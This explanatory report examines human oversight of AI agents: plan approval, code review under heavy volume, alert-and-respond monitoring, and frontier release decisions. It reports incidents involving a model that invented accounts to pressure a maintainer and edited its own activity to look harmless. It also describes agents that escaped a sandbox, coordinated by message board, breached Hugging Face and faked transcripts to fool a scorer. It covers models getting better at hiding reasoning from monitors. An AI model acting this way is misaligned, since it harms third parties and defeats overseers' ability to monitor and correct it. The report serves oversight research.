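Approving a plan in Claude Code also changes how the user supervises everything that follows. The first of the usual options, "Yes, and use auto mode", both accepts the plan and gives up the prompts for carrying it out. A user who wants to check each edit has to choose a different option. Shift+Tab adds to the risk of confusion because it normally switches between modes, but at the approval prompt it approves the plan. Such a mistake would be comparable to the tactical director's near Karbala, which had far worse consequences.

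Reviewing the finished code before merging it into the main project can catch departures from the plan, but it comes too late to prevent a deletion or a message sent along the way. The user needs to check those actions before they run. A rule in Claude Code can require a prompt for particular commands even in auto mode, so a user could approve the plan, leave routine work to the classifier and still decide on each production change. With a handful of prompts a day instead of hundreds, the user would have less reason to approve them without reading.

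An employer can test whether people would then read them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's work from time to time and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. They also suggest tracking whether a reviewer disagrees with the agent less often over time. A falling rate could mean that the agent has improved or that the reviewer is paying less attention, and planted errors would help to tell which. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the results to judge staff instead of supporting them. Reviewers who expect that might start rejecting harmless actions to protect themselves, so the test needs to count false alarms as well as misses.

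## Code review before merging: sign-off on finished work

A *pull request* is a proposal to add changes to a shared software project. The author, who may be a person or an AI agent, prepares the changes in a separate copy of the code, and *merging* makes them part of the main version. Many projects require approval from someone other than the author before a merge. Even if a developer approved none of an agent's commands and never read its plan, a colleague can still review the result later. This review is the last check on much AI-written code, and in at least one company the number of pull requests has grown faster than the number of people reviewing them.

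### What the reviewer sees

The merge is a natural point to require sign-off because the work is complete, visible and still reversible. The reviewer can judge how the parts fit together and see every line that the author added or removed. The main version hasn't changed yet, so a rejection wastes only the work that went into the proposal. The change waits until the reviewer acts, for days if necessary. After the merge, it may reach customers within minutes. The team can still undo the change in the code, but not a payment that the code has already sent.

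The reviewer usually sees the changed lines, the author's description and the results of automatic tests, but not the attempts the agent abandoned or anything it did outside the project. Suppose a developer asks an agent to speed up a report on late payments. The agent tries an idea on the live customer database, locks it for ten minutes, gives up and writes a neat twelve-line change instead. The reviewer sees the good twelve-line change but no record of the locked database.

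Reviewers can easily overlook unchanged code that the change breaks. Passing tests give limited assurance because they check only what somebody thought to test. If an agent deletes an awkward test, a careful reviewer can spot the deletion among the changed lines, but nothing there shows that a test was never written.

### Twice as many pull requests

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer approached the target in the tenth month, and by then about 90 percent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-authored work.

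| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

AI probably didn't cause all of the increase. He and colleagues estimate that adopting and using the tools raised a developer's output about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase affected all developers at once, so the researchers could not tell how much of it came from AI.

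The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. Automated reviewers filled much of the gap. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 afterwards. The number without any human review rose from roughly 11 to 99, and the number with a written human comment rose from roughly 39 to 65. Reviewers as a group were commenting on more changes than before, but they couldn't keep pace with the increase. The median reviewer went on writing comments in about three reviews a month, while approvals without a comment doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the data don't show which ones.

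Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, and adjusting for size, those with the AI label were about as likely as others to get a human review. They received about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer to go from the first human review to the merge. The volume of pull requests seems to have reduced review for all of them, not just AI-authored ones.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found something similar across 224 organisations with AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI. For pull requests with traces of AI, the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand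 lines on every type of pull request.

Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, get even less review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 percent of merged pull requests written by a person with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little stake in a project got such changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than its core members did, the reverse of what one would hope. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that occurred. People who took part were often directing an agent instead of judging its work independently, so a count of human comments can overstate how much human review there was. Many public projects have a single maintainer with no one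 else to ask for a review, which may partly explain these low rates.

### Why few reversals are weak evidence

Despite the thinner review, the share of pull requests that reverse an earlier change fell slightly at the company He and colleagues studied. They reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that the measure misses defects.

A fault leads to a reversal only if somebody notices it, traces it to a particular change and decides that undoing the change is easier than repairing it, and teams often choose to repair. He and colleagues estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes addressed old faults or new ones. They found that in the two weeks after an AI-authored change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature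 in the same part of the code. That is mildly reassuring, though they call the link between a change and later fixes coarse.

Rapid growth also hides faults that take time to surface. In a hypothetical example, a company used to reverse 2 percent of its changes and now reverses 3 percent, always three months after merging. It merges 1,000 changes in January and 1,500 in April. In April it reverses 30 of the January changes, which equals 2 percent of the changes merged in April, so the monthly rate appears unchanged.

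Security holes can stay hidden for years, until an attacker finds one, and a company whose staff read less of its code has fewer chances to find faults of any kind. Merge rates and reversals can't show how many faults reviewers catch. A more direct measure would be to plant known faults in pull requests and count how many the reviewers find, much as Anthropic did with single commands.

### Whether supervision wears down the supervisor

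Hiring more reviewers would help only if they can still tell good code from bad. If Mitchell and colleagues are right that supervising agents erodes this ability, merge review should get much worse, because people learn to judge code largely by writing it, and agents now write much of it.

Some of their argument is based on measured effects. The studies they cite found automation bias, and also that people agree with a system more often if they see its answer before forming their own. Users also treat fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. These are momentary errors of judgement that even a rested expert can make.

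The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on automation in other fields, users' self-reports, and an early study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced connectivity between brain regions. But reduced connectivity during an assisted task does not necessarily mean reduced ability afterwards, and writing an essay is very different from reviewing code. Establishing the effect for code review would require testing the same reviewers repeatedly over months of working with agents.

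Their most worrying idea is a conjecture about how models are trained. Companies often train and evaluate models on signs of user approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident, simplified summaries, which make the next reviewer even less careful. A model might even learn which kinds of fault reviewers tend to miss. Silent approvals, the first step in this process, were rising at the company He and colleagues studied, but nothing in the study suggests that anyone trained a model on them.

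Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorize while keeping track of a plan in progress. This is a good answer for someone supervising an agent live, but a weaker one for merge review, where the work is finished and the reviewer's job is much closer to evaluating a document.

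Several of their remedies would suit merge review:

- Reviewers note down how they would solve the problem before they open the agent's solution.
- Developers regularly do some of their work without AI, to keep their skills.
- Machines check whatever needs no judgement.
- Managers watch whether review time stays flat while the changes become more complex.
- The reviewer is someone who doesn't benefit from the approval, and no productivity target rewards approving quickly.

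Mitchell and colleagues drew these remedies from research on other kinds of automated work and have not tested them together on agents. They also report early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, so a company may find the remedies hard to keep in place.

An impartial reviewer is easier to find for a pull request than for a command prompt, because a colleague can do the review instead of the agent's user. The company with the doubling target lost some of this advantage by measuring progress in merged pull requests, since a reviewer who held up a change also lowered the figure that management was watching. He et al. recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and deciding in advance which changes may merge without human review.

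### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026 an AI model tried to deceive the person reviewing its code. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off their developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project unrelated to the exercise. It then invented several people and used their accounts to press the project's maintainer, who decides what gets merged, to approve the code.

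The maintainer could see the proposed code and the accounts that supported it, but not that one agent was behind them all. When someone challenged the pull request in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to merge the code. A member of the public who was also suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm.

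The agent needed active approval, so the maintainer could also have stopped it by ignoring the request. If the project had merged changes automatically after a week without objections, somebody would have had to notice the danger in time.

The fake accounts made it look as if people had independently agreed. A maintainer who counts supporters can be misled by this, much as the matching screens misled the Patriot crews near Karbala. Reading the code gives the maintainer evidence that doesn't depend on how many accounts approve of it.

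AISI's own staff were on the loop, but they intervened late. The unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving a test system, and staff ended every run within an hour. AISI could have read everything the agent did, far more than the maintainer could see, but it had no monitoring designed to follow the exercise in real time. Afterwards it found 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 runs. It acknowledged that in several cases the margin had been narrow and had depended on human vigilance.

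In nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs in a UK AISI cyber test, the model's actions affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). The test itself was partly at fault. Anthropic found that an error in the instructions had put the intended solution off limits (reported in Constantin, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, 2026). But AISI points out that in some runs the agent overstepped even though it had the instructions it needed.

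In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation for AISI to test whether the model had mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay. When they asked it directly about the same situation, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of bounds. They then added an explicit instruction not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

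A reviewer therefore can't assume that an agent's work is safe because it gives sound answers about right and wrong. The explanations it gives while working are also unreliable. Mythos 5 often used bad arguments to justify continuing. For example, it argued that a file of instructions for AI coding tools meant the maintainer was an AI, though many human developers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and warn that it can mislead anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning. But the gap between the model's answers and its behaviour suggests that a separate copy, asked only to judge a pull request, might object to what the first copy had done. That would need testing, because the model also argued badly when the researchers asked it whether the maintainer was real.

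Six of the seven models in the replays frequently attacked, even though they said, when asked, that this would harm real people. Anthropic found that its newer models began the attack far less often, according to Constantin. Claude Opus 5.5 was the one model that didn't attack in the replays. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect this was partly because it more often noticed that it might be under test, which a maintainer can't count on in a real project.

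### Checking a proof instead of reading the code

A reviewer with no time to read a large change may still have time to read a short statement of what the code must do. *Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, and a small program called a proof checker can confirm every step of the proof. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) writes that he would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it. He argues that it doesn't matter if the model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

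A proof can also cover far more cases than a test. An eight-byte input has about 18 billion billion possible values, and a computer that tried a million per second would need more than half a million years to try them all. A proof can cover them all at once by using what all the values have in common.

Until recently such proofs took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), written with the verification company Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are code that other programs reuse. Claude turned existing tests, which check whether a library crashes when given many varied inputs, into proofs. In the process, it found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

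*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes more proof than one person could read in a career. At 500 lines an hour, reading it all would take 360,000 hours, or about 200 working years. Nobody has to read the proofs if the proof checker is sound, but people do have to read the property being proved and the assumptions about the machine the program runs on.

The properties proved in this project are narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 starting points for tests, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. Within those limits, the program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, but it may still give the wrong answer. A library could turn every photograph upside down without crashing. Malicious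 code that quietly copies passwords needn't crash either, so a no-crash proof wouldn't replace review by a suspicious maintainer.

A property can also look right but be wrong. Suppose a team wants a program that sorts a list of names and asks for a proof that the output is always in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this property, and an agent under pressure to deliver a proof might write that program before one that sorts. The team also has to require that the output contain the same names as the input, each the same number of times.

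In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the software company Succinct describes using Claude to verify the mathematics behind a system called VEIL. An error in the definitions that everyone took on trust had made one theorem weaker than intended. Claude proved the stronger version anyway, and the work uncovered a real bug. But the company found most of the problems it describes only after building a tool to help people audit the proofs, and it recommends building one early.

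Once a team has agreed on a property, it can require every later pull request to come with a valid proof that the code satisfies it. If an agent then rewrites thousands of lines overnight, the reviewer can concentrate on what the property doesn't cover. But if a pull request changes the property itself, a person should read it first and slowly, even if it is only one line long.

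## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face in 2026: alerts and the decision to stop

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI's staff, who were on the loop, saw the first warning signs more than six weeks before the break-in but didn't shut the test down until eight days after the break-in began.

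OpenAI relied on *alert-and-respond* oversight, in which software watches a system and alerts a person if it detects something suspicious, while the system keeps running. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that such monitoring can trigger either human review or an automatic safeguard. This is a form of escalation, but unlike the requests from Waymo's cars, the alerts come from a separate monitor, which can also catch problems that the supervised system hides or doesn't recognize.

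### What staff saw before the break-in

The dates here come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, each in its own sandbox. Many were not allowed to use the internet but could install software from an internal package store. On 12 May, agents in training runs began leaving one another messages in that store, and the first message asked for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the store. At about that time, an internal team saw an agent using the store as a message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.

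On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert because something was scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were also using the package store as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

The agents' heavy use of the store crashed it late on 4 July. After another alert on 5 July, responders found an unauthorized user account and other signs that somebody had gained administrator control of the store. OpenAI took it offline that day, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the store and reported the flaw to the software's maker. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July (all times are UTC unless stated), an agent reached the internet again, and by that afternoon the agents had a new message board.

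On 10 July, an agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face login credentials that users had accidentally made public, and shared them on the board. Early on 11 July, agents extracted confidential credentials from Hugging Face's servers, and that afternoon they began running their own commands on the servers. In under 13 hours, they went from having access to one small part of one system to having administrator access across several clusters (groups of linked servers). The break-in continued until 13 July.

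Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI, and at 17:37 staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July they connected the unusual activity to the attack on Hugging Face.

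| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| First sighting by staff (about 26 May) to first break-in (11 July) | 46 days |
| Alert of 27 June to first break-in | 14 days |
| Evaluations resuming (7 July) to first break-in | 4 days |
| First command on a Hugging Face server to wide access across clusters | under 13 hours |
| First break-in to the alert of 19 July | 8 days |
| Alert of 19 July to the first runs being stopped | 5 hours 34 minutes |

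If the first sign had come with the first command on a Hugging Face server, staff would have had only about 13 hours to act. That command ran just after nine on a Saturday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, and the agents had spread across the clusters by about ten that night. But the 46 days before the break-in gave staff far more time, as did even the two weeks after the June alert.

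### Why the tests continued

Staff noticed the trouble and had ample time to act, but they misunderstood what they had seen and made the wrong decision about how to respond.

OpenAI has not explained why the on-call staff advised against stopping the run on 27 June. They may have thought that tracing the alert to ExploitGym explained it, since a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. If so, they established where the scanning came from without asking whether the test permitted it. The run would also continue by default unless staff had a reason to stop it.

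The early signs were less clear than they look in hindsight. A note asking for a missing file is weak evidence of a coming attack, and a company that halted every odd run would finish few runs. But these were much less convincing reasons for not stopping by 5 July, when responders had evidence that somebody had taken control of a shared system.

OpenAI treated the July discovery as a security fault and closed the routes the agents had used, but it didn't remove their reason for looking for a way out. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. The 198 tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. When the evaluations resumed, agents again faced tasks they couldn't solve, and they were back on the internet within about a day.

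Poor communication also weakened the decision to restart. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Yet one team had seen the board in late May, and the on-call responders had found it on 27 June. The leaders unknowingly erased this evidence when they rebuilt the store.

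The technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. The summary OpenAI published the same day says "should have", which comes closer to admitting a mistake. Companies rarely invent such admissions, so the basic account is credible, but it is incomplete because it omits the reasons for the advice on 27 June and the restart on 7 July.

### The alert that led to a halt

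OpenAI's supervision did not end the break-in. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Many of the agents' runs had already ended on 12 July, and outside investigators could not establish why. Later attacks on OpenAI's own systems triggered its alert on 19 July. If the agents had not attacked those systems, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face, whose investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server.

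The alert came at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco. In the five and a half hours before staff began stopping the runs, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of one of the machines running the package store. Some of the secrets belonged to OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that agents interfered with the tool, but a monitoring tool is much less useful if the system it monitors can obtain its credentials. An agent completed its assigned task three minutes before the halt began.

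Stopping everything took much longer. OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July and had shut down the known workloads of the main research models involved by 23 July. It then found another version of the model still running and shut that down on 29 July. OpenAI therefore needed time to find every place where the model was running, and a stop button for a single run wouldn't have helped with that.

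### Reading the record afterwards

Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files to the main message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

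The agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool an automatic scorer, rather than to steal answers. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to generate the answer to any task. But they believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the answer by the permitted method. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this.

The agents created their own checkpoints. They used words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to coordinate, and some waited for permission before acting. OpenAI describes one case in which an agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO", and the first treated this as authorization and went ahead. This approval was useless as a safeguard because the second agent had no authority to give it, and no person had approved any of this.

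Reviewers who examine such an incident afterwards need a reliable record. METR found that agents had altered parts of at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it studied, or about 7 percent. An agent would appear to run one command while actually running another. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests of the technique, and were aimed at deceiving the scorer, not human investigators. METR thinks the true number is somewhat higher, because its search missed at least one case and subtler changes would be harder to detect.

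The two reports seem to conflict. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see, but METR found false outputs in the transcripts it received from OpenAI. Both could be right if the agent faked a command and the logs accurately recorded what the fake returned. This makes little difference to a reviewer, because the transcript still shows a command that never ran.

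The record was also far too long for people to read. METR says most transcripts are very long, often many millions of tokens (a token is a short piece of text, typically about three-quarters of an English word). If the 1,300 transcripts averaged only one million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read them, or more than 30 working years.

The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack, while an unreleased research model powered the rest. METR reports several errors by its AI readers. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

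The AI readers also tended to take the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. The AI reader didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked a second AI reader to look again, it suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

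METR found no case of its AI readers lying, but acknowledges that it might not have noticed. A model that shares the attackers' habits may also share their blind spots, much as the Patriot radars near Karbala may have shared one false track. People checked as much as they could. In one check, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one, which helped them estimate that they had records of a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. Such a check can't show whether the AI readers interpreted those records correctly.

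### What the investigation left out

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. The questions didn't cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well it responded or whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. They also left out the training runs in May and the attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. As a result, nobody outside OpenAI has publicly examined the decisions that matter most to a history of its oversight. The only account of who knew what in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July is the company's own.

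OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, although the private version contained more than a hundred. METR says the report notes any other removal that was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's model for the analysis.

METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and it worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It acknowledges that this affected its judgement calls in drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator who could demand access wouldn't face the same pressure.

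OpenAI became more open as the work went on. It had planned for a two-day visit and at first shared about 285 transcripts, but it invited METR's team back twice and supplied nearly 1,200 in a second, overlapping set. METR revised its report substantially each time. A report published after the first visit would have drawn on less than a quarter of the transcripts METR eventually reviewed.

ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study. After the reports came out, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI still hadn't published the exact prompt it gave the agents. METR says the instructions permitted only one specified way of attacking the target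 program, but without the full wording, it is hard to judge how clearly OpenAI had told the agents to leave everything else alone.

### Pausing unless the alarm is false

OpenAI has since changed how staff should respond to alerts. Monitors now check agents' actions and written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something concerning. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

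The new rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. On 19 July, staff following it would have paused the runs by 12:33, or by 13:03 if the notification had also taken its full 30 minutes. Both times are before 14:43, when agents read the 956 secrets. On 11 July, agents first obtained credentials from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 and posted them on the message board 26 minutes later. A response that took an hour would have been too late to prevent either, but it would have come more than ten hours before the first command ran on those servers.

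These calculations assume that a monitor would have raised a severe alert at once and that staff would have followed the rule. But someone who expected a hacking test to produce hacking might have dismissed the alert of 27 June as a false alarm within minutes, even though the scanning was real. The rule would work better if an alarm counted as false only when the activity had stayed within the test's limits. OpenAI is developing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorized coordination between agents. This would leave less to the judgement of whoever is on call.

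Strictly, the rule doesn't yet change the default, because a run continues if the person paged is asleep. In August, OpenAI was still working on a system that would end an evaluation if nobody answered within a short time. The company eventually wants a fully automatic shutdown for severe problems, similar to the limits that halt trading without waiting for a person. Stopping is a sensible default for an evaluation, because it mainly wastes computing time and delays research.

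Restarting also needs a rule. OpenAI had interrupted its cybersecurity evaluations once, and the break-in came from runs it launched after deciding to resume them. It now plans to specify who may approve a restart. Evaluations would then resume only after sign-off, but the approver would still need to know what other teams had seen.

### Would the new monitoring have worked?

OpenAI claims that if its present monitoring had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company bases this claim on testing its monitors against records of the incident. The monitors read a model's *chain of thought*, the text in which it works through a problem before acting, as well as its actions. OpenAI was already using such monitors elsewhere, but not on these evaluations.

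There were certainly signs early enough:

| Sign | Time before the first disclosure of credentials by Hugging Face's servers |
|---|---|
| Agent reaches the internet (8 July, 00:06) | 3 days 4½ hours |
| First message on the new board (8 July, 16:01) | 2 days 12½ hours |
| Agent finds Hugging Face users' credentials (10 July, 09:41) | 19 hours |

The first sign that pointed clearly at Hugging Face came less than a day before the servers disclosed credentials and about 30 hours before the first command ran on a server, so OpenAI's claim also depends on which event counts as the breach. To page someone more than a day before the disclosure, the monitor would probably have had to treat forbidden internet access or the message board as severe. Staff had seen both in late May and let the work continue, so a page would have helped only together with the new rule about pausing.

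OpenAI's claim is plausible for this incident, because the agents' reasoning would have given a monitor plenty of evidence. One agent wrote that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Others called the attack unethical and declined to take part. METR found that agents who wanted to falsify their transcripts did not try to disguise their reasoning, and often stated outright that they intended to deceive the scorer.

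But the test was easier than a real one. OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour in old records, and it doesn't say how much of that improvement went into the system behind the claim. A monitor adjusted after developers study an incident should do well on that incident. To find out how it would handle the next one, they would need to test it on misconduct that nobody had used to improve it.

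OpenAI also gives no rate of false alarms. Suppose a company runs 20,000 harmless agents and a monitor wrongly raises a severe alert for one in 1,000. Staff would get 20 false alerts and, at 30 minutes each, spend up to ten hours ruling them out. At one in 100, they would get 200 false alerts and need up to 100 hours. They might then start dismissing alerts quickly, just as the testers of Claude Code quickly approved commands.

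AISI has reported more about how it checked its own monitor, which looks for cheating in model evaluations. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it against cases of cheating that people had identified. It still treats the monitor's counts as minimums because the monitor may miss cases. In one of those evaluations, AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems. A security alert flagged the attempt, and AISI found no damage. The close resemblance to the OpenAI incident suggests that impossible tasks deserve extra monitoring.

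OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for ExploitGym because a system that blocks dangerous actions would hide what a model can do. That is a reasonable argument for removing the blocks, but a much weaker one for leaving the agents' reasoning unread, since a monitor that only alerts staff doesn't change what the test measures until somebody decides to stop the test.

### When models reveal less of their reasoning

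*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper from July 2025, recommended reading models' reasoning but described the method as imperfect and possibly fragile. It asked developers to consider how their choices might weaken the method.

That warning now looks justified. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. The technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reported that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. Recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better at leaving particular content out of it when told to (main results described in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). They still have trouble keeping this up over very long stretches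 of reasoning. The researchers explicitly told the models to leave things out, so the tests don't show how often models do so in ordinary use.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. It found that improvements in a model's basic training help it to reason without writing, and that later stages of training can give it more control over what it writes. The study uses these two abilities as imperfect indicators of how hard a model is to monitor. Much of OpenAI's new alert system relies on models' written reasoning, which the company expects to become less useful as evidence.

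Watching actions as well gives some protection, and OpenAI's monitors do both. But AISI also found that recent models more often escaped from a weakly protected simulated sandbox without alerting a monitor that checked only their actions. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps, so stronger sandboxes make escape harder and monitoring easier.

Some warning signs don't depend on interpreting a model's reasoning. If an agent isn't allowed to use the internet, any successful connection is a reason to pause. Such connections can be hard to detect. OpenAI's agents, for example, sent their requests through a package store that was allowed to go online. OpenAI is now restricting these indirect routes and adding separate alerts for attempts to get around the restrictions.

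## Releasing a frontier model: sign-off by the company that built it

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Before a company offers one to customers, its leaders have to approve the release. They are in the loop for that decision and can take as long as they are willing to delay the launch. In September 2026, OpenAI's leaders shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra at this stage. But a model can do serious harm before anyone considers releasing it. Most of the agents that had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier ran on a model that OpenAI had never released.

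### Who signs

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, sets out the company's procedure. Staff test whether a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of dangerous capability, for instance in hacking. A group of senior employees, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, which the board can reverse. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

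By August 2026 OpenAI considered these rules outdated and was rewriting them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers what laws such as the EU AI Act require.

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on release and informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust helps choose the company's directors and has no financial stake in the company. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which argue that the risks from its models are acceptable. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and expected Anthropic to revise the public text afterwards.

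Anthropic and OpenAI both use outside testers, but each company decides how much outside testing its own model needs before release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the relevant clauses. Anthropic promises evaluations by external parties "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises them "when available and feasible".

### The release OpenAI called off

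OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gangwar (2026) summarizes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, where those faults matter most.

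These accounts describe the kinds of misconduct found in the tests, but not how often the misconduct occurred or what rate OpenAI would have accepted. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far the model fell short of OpenAI's standard. They also can't tell whether the decision was close or whether anyone argued for releasing the model.

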